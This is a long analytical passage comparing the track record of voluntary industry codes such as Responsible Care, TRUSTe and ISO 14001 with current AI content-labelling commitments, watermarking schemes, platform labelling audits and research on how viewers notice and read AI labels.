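The best-studied test of these accounts comes from the US chemical industry. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the industry. Its main trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member company to take part. According to Nash, such codes have emerged only in industries that the public and government regard as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

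Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. In its first decade, the association expelled no one for falling short. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), considered how the program might work anyway. Executives could shame laggards at meetings, new norms could spread among members, and companies could teach each other better methods.

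To test whether it worked, they used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factories' toxic emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than non-members, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than other companies of their size and type, as the second account predicts. In the main model, members improved more slowly than non-members. In another model, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant, partly because that model relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither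 model gave evidence that membership sped up improvement. Yet the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could point to real reductions that they might well have made without the program.

Members may also have differed from non-members in ways that the data missed. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this by using influences that make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at a given plant, such as the situation of the company's other plants. For example, political pressure over a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey would make the whole company more likely to join, including a plant in Louisiana that New Jersey's politics do not otherwise affect. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, the paper estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted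 pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the program. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase is equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the model. The method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up the company's other plants. But all these analyses found that Responsible Care did not reduce its members' pollution in the years when members graded themselves.

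### Privacy seals and self-declared labels

TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold websites a seal to display on their registration and checkout pages as a sign of good privacy practice. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy, using data from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software visited about half a million popular sites, entered a different email address in each sign-up form to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs they offered to check for spyware.

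Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 5.4% failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without one. A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones, but about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had this seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

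TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and charged the companies it certified. By Edelman's account, it had revoked two certifications in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. The membership also seems to have got worse. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 later failed the tests, compared with 3.4% of those certified in January 2006.

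TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. TRUSTe's rules also covered privacy but did not restrict bundled spyware or the volume of email, so a site could follow them and still fail the test. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argues that ordinary users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Viewers may similarly take an AI label to mean that content is false.

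A rival privacy seal, BBBOnLine, examined applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 certified sites failed, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones was not statistically significant. The examination was also slow, and when Edelman wrote, BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later closed the scheme to new applicants.

Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare what data their apps collect, and it shows their answers as privacy labels in its App Store. Nobody routinely verifies these labels, and studies have found that many were inaccurate. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared the labels of 1,759 apps with the apps' contents and network traffic. About a fifth of the apps were labelled as collecting no data. Of these, roughly four-fifths contained tracking software, and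 more than two-thirds contacted a known tracking company the first time they ran. Yue Xiao and colleagues (2023) examined 5,102 apps and also found many whose labels did not match the data they sent.

Some of these developers may have lied, but others probably did not know what their borrowed advertising and analytics code did. Creators who label AI content can make the same honest mistake when they edit a photograph with a tool whose use of AI is not obvious.

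### Schemes with better results

The evidence on ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is more favourable. A certified facility must have an environmental policy, targets, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. Like Responsible Care, the standard sets no limit on emissions, but an outside auditor must confirm that the management system is in use.

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash published two studies of the standard in 2005. "Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance" examined about 3,700 US facilities and found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. "Covenants with Weak Swords" examined more than 3,000 facilities subject to the Clean Air Act and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. That result held after accounting for each facility's record and for the possibility that better facilities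 were more likely to join. The "weak sword" is the audit, which checks a company's procedures but doesn't require it to publish the results. Potoski and Prakash argue that certification helps a company's reputation enough to justify the effort.

Outside audit is the obvious difference from Responsible Care. Another is that some large manufacturers, including Ford and General Motors, required their suppliers to be certified, so suppliers without certification could lose business.

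Researchers disagree more about the 33/50 program, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1991. The agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Releases reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied chemical companies, adjusted for differences between those that joined and those that did not, and concluded that participation significantly reduced releases between 1991 and 1993.

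Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, who later co-wrote the study of Responsible Care, objected in 2006 that the law already required companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals, which damaged the ozone layer. With those two excluded from the analysis, the program did not reduce emissions in several important industries. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe researchers as still divided over whether voluntary pollution programs work, with equal conviction on both sides.

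The 33/50 program had numerical targets, a fixed baseline and a public register of emissions, and experts still could not agree on how much of the improvement it caused. Codes for AI content usually have none of these. No register records what share of a company's AI images carried a mark before and after it signed a code, so when a company reports that it now marks its output, no one can tell how much the code contributed.

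### Why some members follow through

Companies that join a voluntary scheme early sometimes do more than those that join late. Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho (2010) studied Climate Challenge, a program in which US electricity companies promised the Department of Energy that they would limit greenhouse gas emissions between 1995 and 2000. Participants as a group reduced emissions no more than non-participants, but early joiners reduced them more than late joiners. The early joiners were under stronger political pressure in their home states and depended more on regulators' goodwill. Late joiners' participation was largely symbolic, though they could still benefit from the program's reputation.

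Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) followed US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, including some that had promised the EPA to look for, report and correct their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of compliance.

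These results suggest that a credible legal threat may not be enough to change how companies behave. Regular inspection seems to help, because a company that expects inspectors has a reason to make its procedures work. A company that is singled out for a threat may instead make a promise just to end the threat. The finding on poor compliers also gives little reason to hope that a voluntary code will reform the worst offenders.

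Andrew King, one of the two researchers who first tested Responsible Care, takes a similar view of what successful schemes share. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he lists pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Responsible Care began requiring outside certification from all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

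The successful schemes differed from the unsuccessful ones in several ways at once, so nobody can say how much each feature contributes. The evidence is strongest for outside checks, because the schemes that let companies assess themselves most consistently had weak results.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment was to develop "robust mechanisms" such as watermarks for AI-made audio and images. It had no deadline and covered only systems introduced after the watermarking was ready. Nobody monitored the companies' progress, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

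In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

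Provenance and watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%. Much of that came from companies that made no audio or image models, such as Anthropic, which received full marks by default. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged about 84%, higher than the average for any other commitment, and Apple was the only one of them to score zero.

But the score measures whether a company published evidence of a mechanism, not how much of its output carried a mark. Adobe earned its points with a tool that lets creators attach Content Credentials to their work, but creators can choose not to use it. Amazon earned a point for stating that every image and video from its Nova models has a watermark. Wang and colleagues did not test the files. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and some may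 have done more than they reported.

It is also unclear how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. Six of the eight companies with audio or image models sat on the steering committee of C2PA, the group behind Content Credentials, so many of them had a commercial interest in provenance anyway. Average scores were lowest, below 25%, for protecting the files that contain a trained model. Security is hard to assess from public evidence, so secrecy may explain part of that difference. Companies may also find it easier to keep promises to do things they already want to do.

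As in the electricity program, early signatories did better. The July 2023 group averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments better suited the first group's existing business practices. The first group also contained most of the largest AI developers, which have more staff to write policies and reports, so the gap does not show that the later signatories were less sincere.

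### Transparency without an obligation

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more broadly. It scores large AI developers on 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use. Only a few of the questions concern AI content, such as whether a company discloses how people can detect its model's output. But because the scoring has been repeated, the index provides a rare record of whether companies keep up voluntary disclosure after the initial publicity.

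*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable because the 2025 edition introduced many new questions, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several criteria stricter.

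Some of the decline was still real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which is hard to attribute to the new questions because Amazon lost only two points on the same questions. Much of the earlier rise also came from the researchers' own efforts. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and spent months discussing them, and every company they had also assessed in 2023 published something new.

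IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, were all in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a public ranking can set a minimum that prominent companies try to meet, but gives them little reason to exceed it.

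Companies that had signed the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models scored slightly higher than those that had not. The comparison does not show whether signing made companies more open or whether companies that were already more open were likelier to sign.

### Who signed the EU labelling Code

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the EU's Code of Practice on labelling, according to the European Commission's list (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers, who must mark what their systems generate, and 219 signed the section for deployers, who must label deepfakes and some published text. So 56 organisations signed both sections, 47 signed only the provider section and 163 signed only the deployer section.

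The provider section includes many of the companies whose tools people use most, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. If they keep their promises, a small number of signatures could cover a large share of AI content. The deployer section is more mixed, with Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola and the National Bank of Romania listed alongside news sites, consultancies and individuals. Seven local offices of the advertising agency McCann and seven of the agency Universal Media appear as separate signatories. The number of signatories is therefore a poor guide to how much of the content that needs a visible label comes from them.

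About 190 organisations signed the EU's Code of Practice by the end of July, just before the legal duties took effect. The timing suggests the law was a strong motive. Companies also had a practical reason to sign, since the European Commission promised in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that its enforcement for signatories would focus on the Code. Mexico's Clean Industry Program was more generous to participants. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) report that companies with a "clean" certificate could in effect delay inspections and possible fines.

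Announcing Google's decision to sign in Massin (2026), *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, the company's head of EU policy supported transparency but warned that overlapping AI labels and legal notices could make it harder for people to find clear context. A company can evidently have doubts about a labelling scheme and still think it worth joining. The same post listed Apple among the companies working with Google on shared watermarking tools, so Apple's zero for 2024 no longer describes its position.

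Meta refused to sign the general-purpose code in July 2025 (PPC Land, 2026) but signed the labelling Code a year later. It had already earned full marks for provenance under the White House commitments, so the labelling Code may have required fewer changes. If so, Meta fits the account in which companies join when they already do much of what a scheme requires.

The Code has safeguards that Responsible Care lacked. Binding law backs it, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that signatories must accept a section as a whole, so they cannot choose only the easy commitments, although they may later withdraw by letter and lose the benefits. But signing does not require outside certification. A senior executive fills in a form, and any check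 by an authority comes afterwards.

The Code is weaker on platforms. It encourages but does not require signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata marks on content users post there. A company that owns both an image generator and a social network could therefore mark every image it generates, remove the metadata when users upload those images to its network, and still meet the Code's mandatory measures.

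## How a mark gets from the generator to the viewer's screen

Even if a company marks every image its generator makes, viewers may not see a label, because other companies control the software between the generator and the screen. Suppose somebody uses AI to make a realistic picture of a flooded high street, crops it and posts it on a social network, where another user downloads it and reposts it elsewhere. The mark can disappear at any of these stages.

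### What the generator writes

The simplest mark is a standard field in the file's metadata. IPTC maintains a field called Digital Source Type, in which a generator can enter a fixed term for AI-made media. Any program can read or write the field, so the term doesn't prove who put it there. According to IPTC, Meta AI uses the field alone, while OpenAI and Google put the same term inside a signed Content Credentials record.

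Some generators also add a watermark, such as Google's SynthID, which several companies now use. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it was adding SynthID to images alongside Content Credentials, so that a signal would remain if the metadata was lost. It extended the watermark to audio in July.

Not every generator writes a mark. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and inspected the files. Eleven had valid Content Credentials, and four of those also had a SynthID watermark. Four more had only plainer metadata. The last two, both from the company Luma, had a visible logo, but the researchers found no machine-readable mark. Some files may have had watermarks that only their makers can detect. The EU's marking duty did not yet apply to systems already on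 the market before August.

### What editing removes

When the maker of the flood picture crops it, the editing program saves a new file. If the program does not support Content Credentials, it may leave the record out, even if nobody intended that. OpenAI warns developers that editing, converting or sharing a file can remove its metadata. The software's maker could prevent the loss by having the program carry the record over and add an entry for the crop.

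The result of checking a file is hard to interpret once its metadata is gone. OpenAI's verification service looks only for the company's own signals, so a "not detected" result could mean that the image lost its mark, that another company's model made it, or that it is a real photograph.

### Whether the platform reads the mark

A platform can act on a mark only if it checks for that type of mark. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted AI content on five platforms, and IPTC used the results to infer which marks each platform read. Instagram appeared to read the Digital Source Type field but not Content Credentials, while LinkedIn appeared to do the opposite. Pinterest read both, but it could interpret only OpenAI's simpler Content Credentials, not Google's, which followed a different version of the standard. A flood picture from Meta AI might therefore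 get a label on Instagram or Pinterest but not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube, even with its metadata intact.

IPTC recommends that generators write the term in both places, which would help even before platforms improve their software. But a platform may read a mark without telling its users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes used Content Credentials only internally.

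A platform that receives no mark can ask the uploader or try to recognise AI content from other evidence. YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI content since 2024, and in May 2026 it began automatically labelling videos when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator has not declared. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, creators can remove a label they think is wrong unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or Content Credentials identify the video as fully AI-generated.

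YouTube has good reason to treat its detector's guesses as less certain than signed records, because even a detector that is right about 98% of real videos can produce many false labels. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 uploads are AI-made, and that such a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 18 of the 900 real ones. One in six of its 108 labels is then wrong. Letting creators overrule the detector protects people who filmed something real, but it also lets people who used AI remove a correct label.

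### Where the label appears

Platforms also differ in what they require creators to label. In August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube all required creators to label realistic AI content, while X offered a label but did not require it. Instagram's rule covered video and audio but not images, so the maker of the flood picture would not have had to label it there. TikTok accepted a clear caption, sticker or visible watermark instead of its own label.

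Meta has since tightened its rules. At the end of August, Bell (2026), in *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*, reported a rule for AI-generated profiles. On 2 December, Meta announced that Instagram and Facebook would require labels on realistic AI images as well as video and audio. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that the platforms will limit the reach of unlabelled posts they detect until the creator discloses the use of AI or successfully appeals. The policy is too recent for any audit to have tested it.

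Even when a platform applies a label, it may not appear on the screen. TikTok and X show all their AI labels directly. On Instagram and YouTube, some appear only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. YouTube puts the label in the description if the content is unrealistic, animated or only slightly altered. For realistic content, it puts the label on the video in Shorts and directly below the player for longer videos.

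### What survives a download

When another user downloads the flood picture, the platform supplies its own processed copy, which may lack the original metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone. Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect the rest.

TikTok consistently added a new signal to downloaded files, in both ordinary metadata and Content Credentials, to record that it had labelled them. YouTube did so for some files, and the other platforms largely did not. TikTok's practice shows that a platform can pass on its label even if its processing discards the original record. Without such a signal, the next platform has to find a surviving watermark, rely on a detector or ask the new uploader, who may not know that AI made the picture.

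### Audits from 2025 to March 2026

Researchers have measured the combined effect of these losses in two ways. Some look for AI content already on a platform and count how much of it has a label. This approach reflects what users see, but the researchers have to judge what is AI-made. Others upload files they generated, so they know every file should get a label, but their files may not resemble what people usually post.

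AI Forensics, a European research group, took the first approach in June 2025. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that its audit found AI content in about a quarter of the top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. About half of that content on TikTok, and less than a quarter on Instagram, had a label or an AI hashtag. Creators had applied most of the labels. In a follow-up that August, the group examined TikTok accounts that use AI to produce posts automatically. Creators had labelled 30% of these accounts' AI posts and disclosed AI in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%. The group's smaller studies of election content also found most AI posts unlabelled.

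Indicator took the second approach in October 2025. It published 516 posts of AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks, and the platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only what its in-app tool had made. Google did not respond to requests for comment. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve.

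Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Google had also become more consistent about adding Content Credentials. Meta AI still did not seem to add them, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind the standard. Whether a file got a label depended partly on the device Indicator used to upload it.

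### The September 2026 audit

The most detailed audit so far combines both approaches. At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by searching for 20 keywords. Fifteen of these, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", covered subjects on which deception could seriously harm the public, and the other five, such as "madewithai", were about AI.

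Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts, 125 from each platform. They applied the European Commission's guidance on deepfakes from the viewpoint of someone with limited digital skills who watches a post once at normal speed. They identified 177 posts as generated or manipulated, and 75 of those as deepfakes. Of the deepfakes, 43 came from the searches on risky subjects, and 14 of these (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views, so people had seen at least some of the unlabelled ones.

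The 33% figure is imprecise because it is based on only 43 posts. If these were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 47%. Each platform has even fewer posts, too few to support a ranking. AI content found through the AI keywords was much more likely to have a label. This may be because creators who mention AI in a caption are more willing to label the post, or because the caption helps the platform recognise the content.

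For the upload test, the researchers posted their 17 files from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). YouTube received fewer uploads because the researchers tested only video there.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Test uploads labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
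| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 |

Whether a file got a label depended as much on the generator as on the platform. All seven uploads of files from Google's Gemini got a label, compared with one of seven from Kling AI, whose files had metadata but no valid Content Credentials. TikTok and YouTube both say they read Content Credentials, but neither labelled any of the OpenAI files, which had valid ones. YouTube did label a Luma video that had no detectable machine-readable mark, perhaps because YouTube's new detection system recognised the video.

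Rijsbosch and colleagues note that their keyword searches sampled particular subjects, not everything on the platforms, and that their upload test used one account and few files. They also counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing deepfakes. If platforms missed those too, the true labelling rate would be lower than 33%. But five posts in which the researchers found no clear signs did have an AI label, so platforms sometimes have information that a careful viewer can't see. Before discussing their disagreements, pairs of coders agreed on whether a post was a deepfake about 84% of the time.

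The audit measured only labels, though platforms may also delete a deepfake, recommend it less or restrict it by age. Outsiders learn little about how often platforms take these other steps. The EU's public database of moderation decisions has no filter for labels, so researchers cannot use it to check how many posts a platform has labelled.

### What improved, and why it is hard to say

Instagram showed the clearest improvement. In Indicator's earlier test, it labelled only 15 of 105 images made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, it labelled all five test files from those companies. Five files are too few to give a reliable rate, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance. Instagram had probably begun to read marks that it previously ignored.

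Platforms now also apply more of the labels themselves, which makes labeling less dependent on creators' willingness to disclose. Creators applied most of the labels in the earlier audits, but in the September data they applied 42% of those on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. The researchers could not tell who had applied the labels on X and YouTube.

The share of all collected posts with an AI label also rose steadily with the date of upload. Platforms may have been labelling a larger share of AI content, creators may have been disclosing more of it, or there may just have been more AI content to label. If AI content makes up 10% of posts and platforms label half of it, 5% of posts carry a label. That figure would double to 10% if AI content grew to 20% of posts and platforms still labelled half of it, or if AI content stayed at 10% and platforms labelled all of it.

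The law's effect is just as hard to isolate. The EU's duties began in August 2026, only weeks before the researchers collected their data, and existing generators had until December to comply. YouTube's labelled share rose sharply for videos uploaded from July onward. The detector it introduced in May could explain this, but so could the approaching legal deadline. Some companies may have prepared early because of the law, so it may also have caused part of the improvement before August. Repeating the same searches and uploads in 2027 could at least show whether coverage kept rising after the December deadline.

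### Real photographs with AI labels

More sensitive detection can also put AI labels on real pictures. In 2024 Instagram applied its new "Made with AI" label to many ordinary photographs. TechRadar's *Instagram is tagging real photos as 'Made with AI'* reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, blamed the metadata: "People are doing benign things in Photoshop that are technically using AI." Photographers had removed a speck of dust or reduced graininess, the software had accurately recorded that it used AI, and Instagram had turned that record into a misleading label that seemed to describe the whole picture.

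Meanwhile, realistic AI images remained unlabeled on Meta's platforms, according to heise online's *Meta labels real photos as AI-generated*. After the complaints, Meta changed the wording to "AI info". Fstoppers' *Instagram's Optional AI Labels Are Worse Than No Labels at All*, an opinion piece for photographers, objects that the softer label still appears on lightly edited photographs. The new wording is less accusatory toward photographers, but it also gives viewers less information about what AI did.

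The problem returned in 2026. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) describes users' complaints that Instagram had put its "AI Content" label on pictures after minor edits, such as removing a background in Canva, while missing AI-generated images. These individual complaints don't show how common false labels are. The large audits didn't measure this either, because they uploaded only AI content or looked for unlabelled AI content. A platform could therefore improve its score in such an audit by labelling more content of every kind, including real photographs. A better audit would also upload untouched and lightly edited photographs and count the false labels.

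### A watermark that several companies share

Because a watermark can outlast metadata, companies have an incentive to share one that many detectors can read. By July 2026, Google was working on SynthID with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI, according to Massin. In October Google opened its SynthID detector to the public. The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026) reports that people can use it to check images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Fact-checkers can therefore test for several companies' output at once.

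Watermarks have already helped fact-checkers identify widely shared fakes. In July 2026, a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell gravely ill in a hospital bed spread on Reddit and X. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it that had survived screenshots on several platforms, according to the Ukrainian news report *Система детектора дипфейків Google використана для розвінчання містифікації Макконнелла* (Сизов, 2026). In September, British fact-checkers found the same kind of watermark, from OpenAI's tools, in a fake picture of the home secretary, according to Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026). But in both cases, the check came after people had shared the picture. To help viewers sooner, platforms would have to check for the watermark at upload and show a label immediately.

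The detector can also raise doubts about pictures that may be real. Two weeks after Google opened it to the public, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google then updated the tool. A wrong result from a trusted detector could do more damage than a viewer's wrong guess, because people have more reason to believe the detector.

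### Marks in text

Text loses any file metadata when somebody copies it. Anthropic's watermark for text relies on word choice instead. iClarified's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's AI Text, Here's How It Works* (2026) gives an example in which the model writes "overcast" instead of "grey" when either would do. Anyone with the key can estimate how likely it is that Claude produced or processed the passage.

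A simplified scheme shows why such a watermark needs a fairly long text. Suppose that each time the model chooses a word, a secret key divides the possible words into two equal groups, and the model favours one of them. On average, unmarked text takes half its words from the favoured group, while marked text takes 60%. A marked passage of 20 words would typically have 12 favoured words, but about a quarter of unmarked passages would have at least that many by chance. A marked passage of 200 words would typically have 120, and fewer than one in 300 unmarked passages would reach that number.

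Some critics say watermarks make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, below the Code's threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Anthropic's watermark contains nothing that identifies the user or the conversation, so it cannot show who asked for the text.

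Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026. The marking applies worldwide and across Anthropic's products, but the United Nations University notes that it did not initially cover older models. OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU in October. Other signatories of the Code will use their own watermarks.

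A text watermark can mislead just as the metadata on a retouched photograph can. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release written by a person could carry an AI mark because its author asked Claude to translate it or tidy the formatting. The watermark remains even when the EU's editorial exemption means the text needs no visible label. A publisher that labeled all text with a detected watermark "AI-generated" would therefore mislabel some human writing, but if it ignored watermarks, its readers would have to rely on what the author chose to disclose.

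## Whether people notice labels and go on noticing them

A displayed label can still fail in three ways. Some viewers never see it because it is small and they are scrolling quickly. Others see it but misread it, for example by thinking "AI info" on a retouched photograph means that AI invented the whole scene. Others understood the label when it was new but have seen it so often that they no longer respond. Only this last failure is label fatigue, though people often use the term for all three. A larger label may reach people who would miss a small one, but it won't help those who misread the wording, and people may tire of it just as quickly.

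### Labels that people never see

People often missed small security signs in web browsers long before AI labels existed. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews several experiments that show this. In one, Whalen and Inkpen tracked the eyes of 16 people who were browsing normally, and none of them looked at the lock icon that marks a secure connection. In another, Egelman and colleagues sent participants emails with links to fake websites. Among those using Internet Explorer, 90% were fooled when the browser's warning did not interrupt them, compared with 45% when it did. That study was small, with 60 participants in all.

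Most AI labels on social media don't interrupt users either. In *Human or AI?*, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) of the Dais, a Canadian policy institute, tested how much that matters. They ran an experiment in late 2024 with 2,472 residents of Canada. A browser extension collected the first 50 posts from each participant's Facebook feed and added two AI-generated posts. One group saw the AI-generated posts without a label, another saw a small notice at the top of each, and a third saw a screen that covered each one until they removed it.

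The small notice did not significantly affect whether participants remembered, believed or would share the posts. The same share of participants, 39%, called the labelling effective whether they had seen the small notice or no label at all. These answers are clearly weak evidence, but the match suggests that many participants never registered the small notice. Without eye tracking, the researchers could not rule out that people saw it and ignored it.

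The covering screen did better on this question, at 60%. Its clearest effect was to keep people away from the posts. The share of participants who remembered seeing them fell from 46% to 39% for one post and from 67% to 43% for the other. Among those who did remember them, the screen made no significant difference to belief or sharing. That comparison is less reliable, because people who removed the screen had chosen to look at the post and may differ from those who saw it uncovered.

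People seem to look at a small label when they have a reason to. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people 240 faces, half of them AI-generated, for four seconds each. Some faces had the label "Made with AI", some had "Made by a human" and some had none. The labels were wrong as often as they were right, and they were in the bottom right corner, where participants had to move their eyes to read them.

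The labels did not change how soon participants first looked at the image. Participants made more fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) on labelled faces, but each was shorter, so total viewing time stayed about the same. Some of the extra fixations may have been on the label, since the researchers counted fixations anywhere on the image. They also recorded electrical activity in the brain and found weak signs that participants registered the label and reacted when it contradicted the face, but the ranges of plausible values included zero. Participants had to judge after every picture whether AI had made it, so they had more reason to look for a label than someone scrolling through a feed.

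Labels that take a click to open probably reach very few people. In Akhawe and Felt's data, users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, and nobody opened the "Technical Details" in Firefox's warnings. The AI labels that Instagram and YouTube put in a post's description may reach a few more, because people also open descriptions for other reasons.

### Labels that people misread

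Once people look at a label, they generally understand that it refers to AI. Gamage and colleagues compared ten designs that varied in tone, colour and icon, position, and amount of detail. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study that reviews this work, every design led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but their trust in the label depended on the design.

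A label's wording also affects what people infer about the content. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2023) tested nine terms on thousands of people in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China. Lockhart and Tessono report that participants consistently associated "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content. Participants understood "AI-generated" as describing how the content was made, and the term did not prompt them to consider whether it was truthful.

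People may also misjudge how much of the work AI did. LeeYouk cites research by Altay and Gilardi that linked readers' scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that the process was fully automated. An artist interviewed for LeeYouk described a backlash against an animator who had used AI to adjust an animation's colours. The interviewee thought a general AI label had overshadowed the rest of the animator's work on it. The EU's separate icons for generated and modified content partly address this problem. Any finer distinction would probably have to fit on the label itself, because so few browser users opened an explanation.

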